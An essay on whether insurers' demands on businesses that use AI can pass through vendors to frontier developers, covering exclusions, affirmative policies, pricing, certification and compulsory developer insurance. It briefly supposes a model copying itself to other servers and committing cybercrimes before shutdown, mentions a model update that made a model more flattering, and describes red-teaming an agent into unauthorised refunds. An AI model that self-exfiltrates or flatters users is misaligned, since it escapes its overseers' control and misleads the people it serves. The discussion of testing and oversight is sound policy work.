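# Whether insurance pressure on companies that use AI reaches the developers of frontier models

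## Who is insured against AI losses, and how an insurer's demand could reach a developer

Most insurance against losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is sold to businesses that use AI rather than to the companies that build it. A handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. They hold little cover relative to the claims they face (OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million), so insurers have few occasions to tell them directly how to test or restrict a model. But insurers also cover shops, banks, hospitals and law firms, many of which now depend on the developers' models. If an insurer makes a demand of such a business, the business might pass it on through its suppliers until it reaches a developer that never bought a policy.

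People expect this of insurers because insurers have done it before. Fire underwriters founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still adopt its model codes as law. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives this example. It argues that insurers have become the most important de facto regulators of AI use in the United States, though so far they regulate mainly by withdrawing cover. Whether this pressure reaches developers depends on who has a contract with whom and what each contract makes each party pay.

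### One loss, three companies

Suppose a retailer (the deployer) puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a program that uses an AI model to answer customers and take actions such as issuing refunds. The retailer bought it from an application vendor, a company that builds products on somebody else's model, and the vendor pays a frontier developer for access to that model under a separate contract. The retailer has a contract with the vendor but none with the developer, so it has to go through the vendor for anything it wants from the developer.

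Suppose that one weekend the agent tells 5,000 customers they may return clearance goods for a full refund, which the retailer's rules forbid. The refunds average $120 and total $600,000. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, describes a real but far smaller case, in which Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. CSIS puts that loss at 812 Canadian dollars. The retailer's loss is larger because the agent repeats its mistake. An article in the National Law Review points out that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, while a bad email from an employee reaches one.

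Assume for now that the retailer holds a policy that covers this loss. Before selling it, the insurer underwrote the risk, meaning it decided whether to cover the retailer, at what yearly price (the premium) and on what conditions. One condition might be that a human approve any refund above $500. The retailer pays the first $100,000 of the loss, and the insurer pays the other $500,000.

The insurer can then try to recover its money through subrogation, its right to take the retailer's place and sue whoever caused the loss. But it acquires only the rights the retailer had, and the retailer's contract has a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. The cap is the past twelve months' fees, $90,000, so the insurer stays at least $410,000 out of pocket. An indemnity from the vendor, which is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from a stated kind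 of claim, would have helped. Developers commonly give one for copyright claims but leave most other losses under the cap.

Suppose the fault lay in an update to the model, and the agents of 2,000 other businesses made similar promises the same weekend. Insurers call it a correlated loss when one cause leads many policyholders to claim at once. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently, so that everyone's premiums cover the few who claim. A shared model undermines this because the losses are no longer independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but cannot afford one AI provider's mistake that turns into thousands of claims. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, coded the public claims of 26 insurance products, endorsements and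 exclusions and found none that offered to cover correlated losses building up across many insurers.

Correlated loss also gives an insurer a reason to ask which model each customer uses, even when no single customer looks dangerous. Insuring 10,000 careful retailers that all use one model may be riskier than insuring careless retailers spread across five models.

### What deployers' existing policies cover

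A typical business holds several policies that might apply to an AI loss, and most of them predate the technology. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, matches kinds of AI loss to kinds of policy. An accident with an autonomous vehicle fits general liability or product liability insurance. Discrimination by a hiring tool may fall under employment practices insurance, and investors' claims that a company overstated its AI may trigger the policy that protects directors and officers. Privacy losses may be covered by cyber insurance or by technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a technology service fails its customers.

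These policies can pay for AI losses without mentioning AI. A policy that neither names nor excludes AI gives silent AI cover, and whether it pays for a given loss is open to argument. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, and a refund invented by the retailer's AI agent hardly fits any of these. The cyber insurer may object because nobody hacked anything. According to the National Law Review, the agent's false answer might count as a professional error, false advertising or a consumer-protection matter, but several policies can look relevant without any of them paying. The law firm Fenwick calls this "gap risk". Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, written by lawyers who advise policyholders, warns that insurers may also invoke existing exclusions for contractual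 liability against AI claims, and a promise to a customer can resemble a contract.

Most insured AI risk is in this unsettled state. Aon estimates that more than 90% of it is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. CSIS attributes a similar figure, for AI agents alone, to a July report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI policies. Aon and AIUC both do business in the kind of cover that would replace silent cover, and nobody can count silent exposure the way they can count policies, so the number is best read as "nearly all".

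A policy that is silent on AI puts no pressure on developers, because an insurer that never asked about AI has set no conditions on its use and charged nothing for the risk. CSIS quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. The retailer's insurer may well have to pay for the refunds, but it made no demands about AI before the loss.

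### The exclusions of 2026

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the US industry uses. Its three optional generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026. Verisk describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). With form CG 40 47 attached, a general liability policy no longer pays when generative AI causes bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes such bodily injury and property damage from products and completed operations coverage, which covers harm that a firm's goods or finished work cause later.

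ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big “I”, a US association of independent insurance agents, notes that the definition does not distinguish between a tool that a business built and a service that it bought. The definition also does not distinguish between a well-tested model and a poor one. Under CG 40 47, the retailer loses the same cover whichever developer's model its agent uses.

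Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, searched state records and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A year earlier there had been none. One insurer can account for dozens of these filings because they are recorded state by state, and a filing in force means only that the insurer may attach the exclusion to a policy. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Nobody has published how many policies carry the wording.

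Regulators have put up little resistance, though reported approval rates differ widely. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, a figure that CSIS repeats. Big “I” reports that Insuraviews, which tracks filings, put the approval rate at just over 41% for filings between 1 January and 21 April, with fewer than 1% refused. The two figures probably measure different things. Insuraviews included insurers of every size, and because so few filings were refused, most of those not approved must have been awaiting a decision or have ended some other way. On either figure, an insurer that asks for the option can expect to get it.

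Insurers have used the option sparingly. AIG and Chubb are among those that have it, and an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In November, Hunton described the rollout as still limited. In December, *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London disputes firm Stewarts, found that AI exclusions had not yet spread widely to cyber policies, where they might destroy the product's commercial value. Brokers are also resisting the exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Its chief executive warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" in an interview reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

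The ISO forms would change little for the retailer, because general liability insurance was already unlikely to cover its refund losses. Other insurers' exclusions would hurt it more. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one from W. R. Berkley that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, and one from Hamilton Select that removes generative AI from professional liability cover. An insurer that has excluded a loss no longer has a reason to care which model caused it. The retailer then bears the whole $600,000 loss and has good reason to complain to its vendor, but it has no underwriter's list of requirements to support the complaint.

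### Who sells cover that names AI

Affirmative AI cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes stated losses from AI. It is the only one of the three arrangements in which an underwriter has to examine the AI before quoting a price. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has sold its aiSure product since 2018. The buyer and insurer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Most of the other specialists are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while larger insurers carry the risk. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 that covers underperformance and hallucinations (confident false output, as in the retailer's case). AIUC followed in July 2025 with cover tied to an audit against its own standard, and Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 for mid-sized and large companies that deploy generative AI.

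Armilla offers coverage limits of up to $25 million, and Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million. These limits are ample for a weekend of losses at one retailer, but they would not cover much of the cost of a lawsuit over a death or a mass privacy breach.

Established insurers have added AI wording to policies they already sold, sometimes with conditions that exclude ordinary users. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement of October 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. That leaves out the retailer and businesses like it, which are the larger group. CSIS's explanation is that only a company that controls its model can show the underwriter how it was trained and tested. Hunton found that some affirmative policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose.

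A newer product comes closer to meeting the retailer's needs. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will offer a standalone policy from 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. The policy is meant to pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gives inaccurate output, and it may cover the cost of correcting what the agent said.

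Leung and colleagues found public offers of affirmative cover in 52.7% of the cells in their matrix where the market takes any visible position, more than exclusions and silent positions combined. They call this figure an upper bound because they coded what sellers advertise, not the wording of signed policies. The figure measures the variety of cover on offer, and Aon's estimate suggests that little of the insured risk has moved to these products.

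### The route in four steps

For the retailer's insurer to change what a frontier developer does, four things have to happen in order.

1. The deployer bears a loss, and its insurer pays for it.
2. The insurer treats some models or developers differently from others, in price, in conditions or in willingness to cover.
3. The deployer can demand better terms from its suppliers or take its business elsewhere.
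4. The developer finds that making the model safer is its cheapest response.

An insurer's concern reaches a developer's safety practice only if every step holds. If each of the four steps held half the time, given that the earlier ones had, the concern would get through in one case out of sixteen. Opinions differ on which steps hold. CSIS believes that underwriters could discipline AI use if they had incident data and independent checks. It also reports the doubts of the insurance scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. Others think the chain breaks nearer the developers, because of their market power.

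The first step can fail because the loss may be smaller than the retailer's deductible, an exclusion may apply, or customers may accept the loss when a refund never arrives. The kinds of AI incidents that occur can also differ from the kinds that lead to claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property.

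At the second step, the insurer needs a reason to ask about the model and a way to judge the answer. It may find it easier to ask whether a human approves large refunds, which it can check, than whether one developer's model makes up store policies less often than another's. CSIS notes that insurers often cannot see which models their customers run. The filing specialists at Insuraviews expect insurers eventually to keep blanket exclusions for some customers and restore cover for AI use that others disclose and can have audited. Insurers would then at least ask about AI use, although a retailer could satisfy them equally well by describing its own controls or the developer's.

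The third step depends on bargaining power. Suppose the retailer pays a premium of $40,000 and the insurer offers 10% off for an agent built on a better-tested model. The retailer would save $4,000 a year, which is little compared with the $90,000 it pays the vendor in fees and the trouble of replacing a system its staff have learned to use. It would have a much stronger reason to act if the insurer refused to cover the agent at all. Even then, the retailer would complain to the vendor, which may be able to fix the problem without involving the developer, by adding a rule that blocks any refund not listed in the retailer's own policy file.

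At the fourth step, a developer that does feel the pressure could respond without changing the model, by offering a wider indemnity, cutting its price, paying for a certificate, or publishing documents that satisfy an underwriter. Any of these may cost less than retraining. The developer might also train the model to stop inventing refunds, as the retailer's insurer wanted, but that would leave its precautions against rarer and more serious misuse unchanged.

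## The case that customers' insurers can move developers

Many businesses will not buy from a supplier that cannot show proof of insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist expect this practice to make AI safer. They say that "in order to win enterprise contracts, vendors need insurance", and that insurers will decline to cover a vendor until it has put certain safeguards in place. They also say that smaller AI vendors have already bought policies to make their promises to customers as credible as Microsoft's.

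Rajiv Dattani, Rune Kvist and Cristian Trout would all profit if buyers behaved this way. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which sells AI certification and the insurance that depends on it, and Trout was consulting for the company when they wrote the piece. Kvist has also worked for a developer, as a product lead at Anthropic.

Most vendors of this kind build on another company's model, so the argument also has to show how pressure on a vendor reaches the frontier developer. Suppose an insurer will cover the retailer's vendor only if its agent invents a store policy in fewer than one in 100,000 test conversations. The vendor can add filters. If the agent still fails, the vendor has to ask the developer for a better model or switch to a rival developer's model. A developer whose model makes hundreds of vendors fail the same test will hear from many of them.

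Insurers would push for this out of self-interest. They can sell AI policies only if businesses adopt AI, and they make money on those policies only if claims stay below the premiums.

### Insurance as a condition of doing business

CSIS uses oil tankers to illustrate the power of withholding insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian crude from the insurance that pays for spills and collisions. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the tankers had almost nowhere to unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS concludes that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. The tanker case is extreme because terminals required the insurance and governments had ordered insurers to withhold it. A retailer can still run an uninsured AI agent if its board accepts the risk and its customers don't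 ask about insurance.

CSIS hopes for a milder version, in which insurers attach conditions to cover. Businesses would adopt safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards would become standard and therefore cheaper, and more businesses would then feel able to use AI.

A retailer whose insurer has excluded AI gets no such list of conditions. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) argues that exclusions could improve safety anyway. A company that must pay for its AI's mistakes will want evidence that the AI is safe, so losing cover creates demand for the testing and outside checks that research institutes have long recommended with little success. She cites techUK, a British trade association, which argued that safer systems should earn lower premiums and that insurers need more transparency about models' data and training. The advisers she quotes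 tell companies to keep humans in charge of high-impact decisions and to maintain an inventory of their AI systems. A deployer can do both without asking anything of a developer, so her argument depends on deployers also demanding the transparency that techUK describes.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such a market. CSIS took its estimate of silent cover from this report. Its 37 authors include staff of Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurers QBE and Generali, but only the lead author, Trout, who worked for AIUC by then, takes responsibility for every claim.

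Both Riedenstein and the July report draw on cyber insurance. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers of the 2010s with making it standard to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login such as a code from a phone. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much sooner, and blunted the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021, if they had agreed on minimum requirements. They admit that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers reduce harm, but they cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. However, firms that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

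### Price

If a riskier model costs more to insure, deployers have a reason to prefer a safer one. The idea predates today's AI: the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted in 2001 that insurers would charge businesses according to the software they ran. The July report gives a schematic formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

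Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry that uses it. Accumulation is an extra charge for correlated losses.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model affects the retailer's premium. If an incident costs the insurer $500,000 and happens once in every 20 million conversations, an agent that holds a million conversations a year has an expected annual loss of $25,000. With the system and sector terms set to 1, adding 20% for correlated loss raises this to $30,000. If the insurer keeps a quarter of the premium as its margin, the retailer pays $40,000 a year. With a model that caused incidents half as often, it would pay $20,000.

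Some insurers already give discounts large enough to notice. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Malpractice insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted practices drawn from a shared study of past claims. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, but the discounts were at most one of several causes.

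In each of these lines of insurance, the policyholder who earned the discount also controlled the hazard. A retailer doesn't control the model, so a discount can influence the developer only if it leads retailers or their vendors to switch suppliers, and the developer loses enough sales to notice. The models also have to differ in risk, and Trout and colleagues have some evidence that they do. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books and other texts from models of similar age and ability, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards.

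For this pressure to work, insurers must also cover losses caused by faults in the model. The July report advises insurers, for now, to exclude losses that arise from failures of upstream model providers. Insurers that did so would lose most of their reason to charge customers more for using a riskier model.

### Access

An insurer can also refuse to quote unless the deployer uses an approved model or holds a certificate. A refusal gives the deployer a stronger reason to act than a discount does, especially when its own customers won't sign a contract without proof of insurance. The deployer then has to find a vendor that qualifies, and a vendor that fails to qualify because of its model has to raise the problem with the developer.

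Part of this route exists. CSIS reports that in February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated voices, became a named policyholder of AIUC, whose cover depends on its AIUC-1 audit. Other companies deploy ElevenLabs' product, so an insurer's conditions have reached at least one level up the supply chain from the companies that use AI.

Large buyers could extend such conditions to their suppliers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat insurance, auditing and purchasing rules as pressures that reinforce one another. They point to the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and whose standards shape how its suppliers design and test products, and to Walmart and Apple, which set labour and environmental rules for their suppliers. If a buyer of that size copied an insurer's requirement into its purchasing rules, the requirement would bind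 even suppliers that had no dealings with the insurer.

The access route fails if even one insurer sells without requiring the certificate, because deployers who dislike the requirement will buy from that insurer. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to require minimum controls in every policy they back. An insurer that needs reinsurance could not then undercut its rivals by requiring less of its customers. The certificate must also require something that only the developer can provide, such as a model that passes a test without the vendor's filters.

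### Information

The third mechanism affects even deployers that never buy AI insurance. Insurers pay for tests of AI systems, and buyers who see the results avoid products that score badly. A developer that wants those sales has a reason to improve its scores.

The July report describes several kinds of test. A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails at the work it will do, for example by running thousands of ordinary customer questions through the retailer's agent and counting how often it invents a policy. The insurer can use the results to estimate how often incidents will happen. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail, perhaps by coaxing the agent into paying refunds it should refuse, so that the insurer can estimate how bad incidents could get. Trout and colleagues would rather insurers base prices on such tests than on past claims, because past claims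 involve models that deployers may already have replaced.

Other firms already test AI systems for a fee. By some estimates, Britain alone has more than 500 firms that offer AI assurance, but few if any are accredited by the national body. Trout and colleagues think insurers would demand better tests because an insurer that relies on a bad test pays the resulting claims.

Insurers cannot do this without help. CSIS says AI is hard to insure mainly because insurers do not know how their customers use it. It wants governments to license independent verification organisations, which would test systems against measurable standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would apply the idea directly to developers. Those that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed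 verifier within a year, and again every six months. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the July report, has objected that developers would shop for lenient verifiers, as bond issuers shopped for lenient credit ratings before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would police the verifiers' independence and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at stake.

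The July report also proposes that developers share data with insurers. A developer can see which version of a model a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off content filters, and how often its safeguards block the customer's requests. Such data would help an insurer judge the customer, but a buyer choosing between developers needs comparable results. Tomei and colleagues therefore want AI companies to publish standard disclosures that insurers and purchasing departments could read without specialist knowledge.

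This would work only if developers gave testers enough access. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because some releases, such as Anthropic's Mythos, were restricted and the leading models all scored near the top on public benchmarks.

### Why a small number of developers could help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, according to the July report. The report treats this concentration as a danger because of correlated loss, but it also means that one developer's fix can reach many businesses. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many users complained. A single company's decision was enough to fix the problem, whereas an insurer that wants 10,000 retailers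 to train their staff has to persuade each one.

Competition could also lead other developers to copy a change that one developer makes. Trout and colleagues note in their opinion piece that after Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover copyright claims against its customers, OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. They expect rivals to match other commitments that customers value. According to the July report, most companies building on these models keep a backup with a second developer, which would make a threat to leave more believable.

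Developers also have sales to gain from reassuring customers. Some 60% of business leaders in a survey that the July report cites said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors. Tomei and colleagues offer a formula for this hesitation:

Risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the result might vary, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the retailer expects its agent to save $200,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $300,000, and its λ is 0.8. The project is worth minus $40,000 to the retailer, so the retailer turns it down. If a more reliable model cut the standard deviation to $100,000, the project would be worth $120,000, and the developer would gain a customer.

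A rival has to match a commitment only if it would otherwise lose sales, so buyers must be able to see the commitment and compare it with other offers. They can do this easily with a copyright promise, because it is a contract clause that their lawyers can read. To compete on how rarely its model invents refunds, a developer would need a test that buyers trust.

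## The case that the pressure stops before it reaches developers

Even if buyers had such a test, somebody would have to act on the results. Some sceptics think nobody will, because insurers won't know what to demand and deployers won't have the power to insist on it. Others accept that some demands will reach developers, but expect them to concern losses such as refunds that an AI made up. They argue that the worst harms fall on people who never bought anything from a developer or its customers, so developers must carry insurance themselves.

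### Weak deployers and uninformed insurers

Ideally, each contract between retailer, vendor and developer would put a loss on whichever company could prevent it most cheaply. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, supported this approach in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. It recommended giving developers, users and the companies between them wide latitude to divide liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who have no contract to negotiate. A developer that had agreed to pay for refunds its model invented would already have a reason to prevent them. But a developer that writes the contract does not have to agree to this, and a vendor with few alternative suppliers will probably sign anyway. If the insurer then charges the retailer more, the penalty falls on the company with the least control over the model.

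The insurer may not know what to ask for either. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that insurers commonly use to judge whether they can cover a new risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three and strained five more. The most basic failure was that insurers lack information, even about whether a customer has the controls it claims to have. An insurer in this position can exclude AI, limit its cover or charge everybody more, but it can't tell the retailer what to require of its vendor.

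### The warning from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) addresses a related proposal to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Developers would insure themselves against this liability, so the proposal would depend on insurers rewarding the safer ones. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers would not do so, because cyber insurers largely failed to reward their safer customers.

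In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff judge that it did little to strengthen customers' security.

One reason was poor data. US companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other incidents, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

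Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while some old accounts still lacked it. Inspections required expertise and money, and an insurer that insisted on them might lose customers to one that didn't. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and sector, so better security earned little or no discount.

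In the earlier example, a model with half as many incidents cut the retailer's premium from $40,000 to $20,000. But an insurer that set premiums only by revenue and sector would charge $40,000 for either model. The safer model would still reduce claims, but the insurer would keep the savings.

Cyber insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes how the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record in court. This lowers the cost of the incident but leaves the insurer without evidence about which safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards.

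Nearly all of this evidence concerns the insured firm. The missing reports, the questionnaires and the crude prices made it hard for insurers to judge how well a customer protected its own network, even though the customer had to answer their questions. Insurers will probably find it harder to judge a developer, which is two contracts away and doesn't have to answer.

Many businesses rely on Windows or Amazon Web Services, so their insurers could face many claims at once. Insurers responded by excluding some catastrophes, such as state-sponsored attacks, and by strictly limiting how much cover they sold. These measures protected insurers without requiring anything of Microsoft or Amazon, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond the same way to widely shared AI models.

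This shows how insurers prefer to deal with a shared supplier, but not that they pressured one and failed. A shared supplier could also be easier to assess in one respect, because an insurer could test a model once and use the result for every customer that runs it, whereas it must examine each customer's network separately.

Schwarcz and Wolff allow some exceptions. They think insurers could gather good data on self-driving car crashes, for example, because these are hard to hide. For most other AI risks they want regulation before harm occurs, including mandatory incident reports, audits and tests. They approve of California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. They also admit that regulators would find it just as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards work.

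### The reply about cyber insurance

Trout (2026), who says he completed the underlying research before he joined AIUC, responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He agrees that insurers can end up paying for lawyers instead of safety, but he thinks the cyber market has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual machines for intrusions. He also thinks critics make too much of the missing loss data, because every new risk starts without any and a live AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear power plant.

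Part of this improvement came from suppliers. Large cloud providers already hold much of the information insurers want about the providers' customers, and Trout says partnerships with them helped make continuous scanning possible. This suggests a dominant supplier will work with its customers' insurers when it has a reason to. But the cloud providers were helping insurers inspect customers, whereas the retailer's insurer needs a developer to let it inspect the developer's own product.

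Trout also defends crude pricing. A premium based on company size and the scale of deployment still rises as a business uses more AI, so it discourages excessive use and gives the industry as a whole a reason to show that its products are safe. But a deployer would pay the same premium whichever model it used, so a developer that spent heavily on safety would have to share any fall in premiums with rivals that had spent nothing.

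In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That is good evidence that insurers will eventually sell more AI cover, but Schwarcz and Wolff accept that the cyber market grew, so its growth doesn't show that insurers will make AI safer.

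### Harms that customers don't pay for

Even insurers with good data and demanding customers might press developers about the wrong risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more and funding safety research. Harm falls overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout thinks this can happen only where companies would otherwise take too little care, so he begins by looking for such cases.

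Trout separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from accidents that hurt third parties. The retailer's refunds are a product accident. Buyers who expect a product to cost them money will pay less for it or choose another, so its maker has a reason to improve it even without insurance. He concludes that insurers have limited scope to make makers more careful about product accidents.

This conclusion is weaker when a few developers dominate the market. Trout's own review of economic theory finds that companies tend to take too little care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is, or when it has few close substitutes. Both conditions could apply to AI models. A developer with enough market power to ignore the retailer's insurer might also be able to ignore the retailer's complaints.

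Third parties can't protect themselves by buying something else. One of Trout's examples is a model that, while still being tested, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims have bought nothing from the developer, and there is no deployer whose insurer might object. Market pressure gives the developer little reason to take care in such a case, so its incentive comes mainly from the threat of being sued.

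Trout gives several reasons why this threat is too weak for catastrophes, which he defines as rare accidents that cost more than $100 million:

- Developers are racing for market share, and money spent on preventing rare accidents does little to win it.
- Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use many of the results for free.
- A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each would rather leave the cost of prevention to the others.
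- Young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate dangers they have never experienced.

A company may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. In 2025, Trout considered which companies could pay a $20 billion liability, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could, that most AI start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising money from investors. He therefore gives bankruptcy less weight than the race for market share when he considers the largest developers.

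Deployers' insurers have little reason to worry about these catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, the retailer's insurer would probably owe nothing, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the developer guards against such attacks.

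### Making developers buy insurance

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of the independent verification organisations that CSIS favours. The FRONTIER Act, which would make such verifiers compulsory for the largest developers, reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, and Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Under most of these plans, developers choose and pay their own verifiers, which encourages them to look for lenient ones, as Weil warned. By contrast, an insurer that approves an unsafe developer has to pay claims out of its own capital.

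Developers would normally choose and pay their insurers too, so insurers could compete by asking fewer questions, as they did in cyber insurance. An insurer also pays no more than the policy limit, so with a limit of $50 million it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would therefore need high limits and some way to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient insurer.

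Trout proposes a mandate that would deal with both problems. It would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer would cover all these developers, so no rival could win customers with looser safety requirements, and the insurer would benefit from any research it funded. The mandate would also prohibit pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout says Google and Microsoft already use captives, and he objects that a subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its owner.

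Ideally the specialised insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own together. If five developers share losses equally and one causes $10 billion of insured damage, each pays $2 billion, so each has a strong reason to check on the other four. But the developer at fault also pays only $2 billion, so the mutual would have to charge riskier members more to stop them from taking advantage of the rest. If the same developer had insured itself through a captive, its own corporate group would bear the whole loss, and the other four would have nothing at stake.

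Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual voluntarily. If they refused, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and require insurers to provide it through a shared company. US nuclear operators use both arrangements. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Trout both have a commercial interest in AI insurance through AIUC. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making developers partly liable for one another's catastrophes, which might lead them to set up a mutual voluntarily, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

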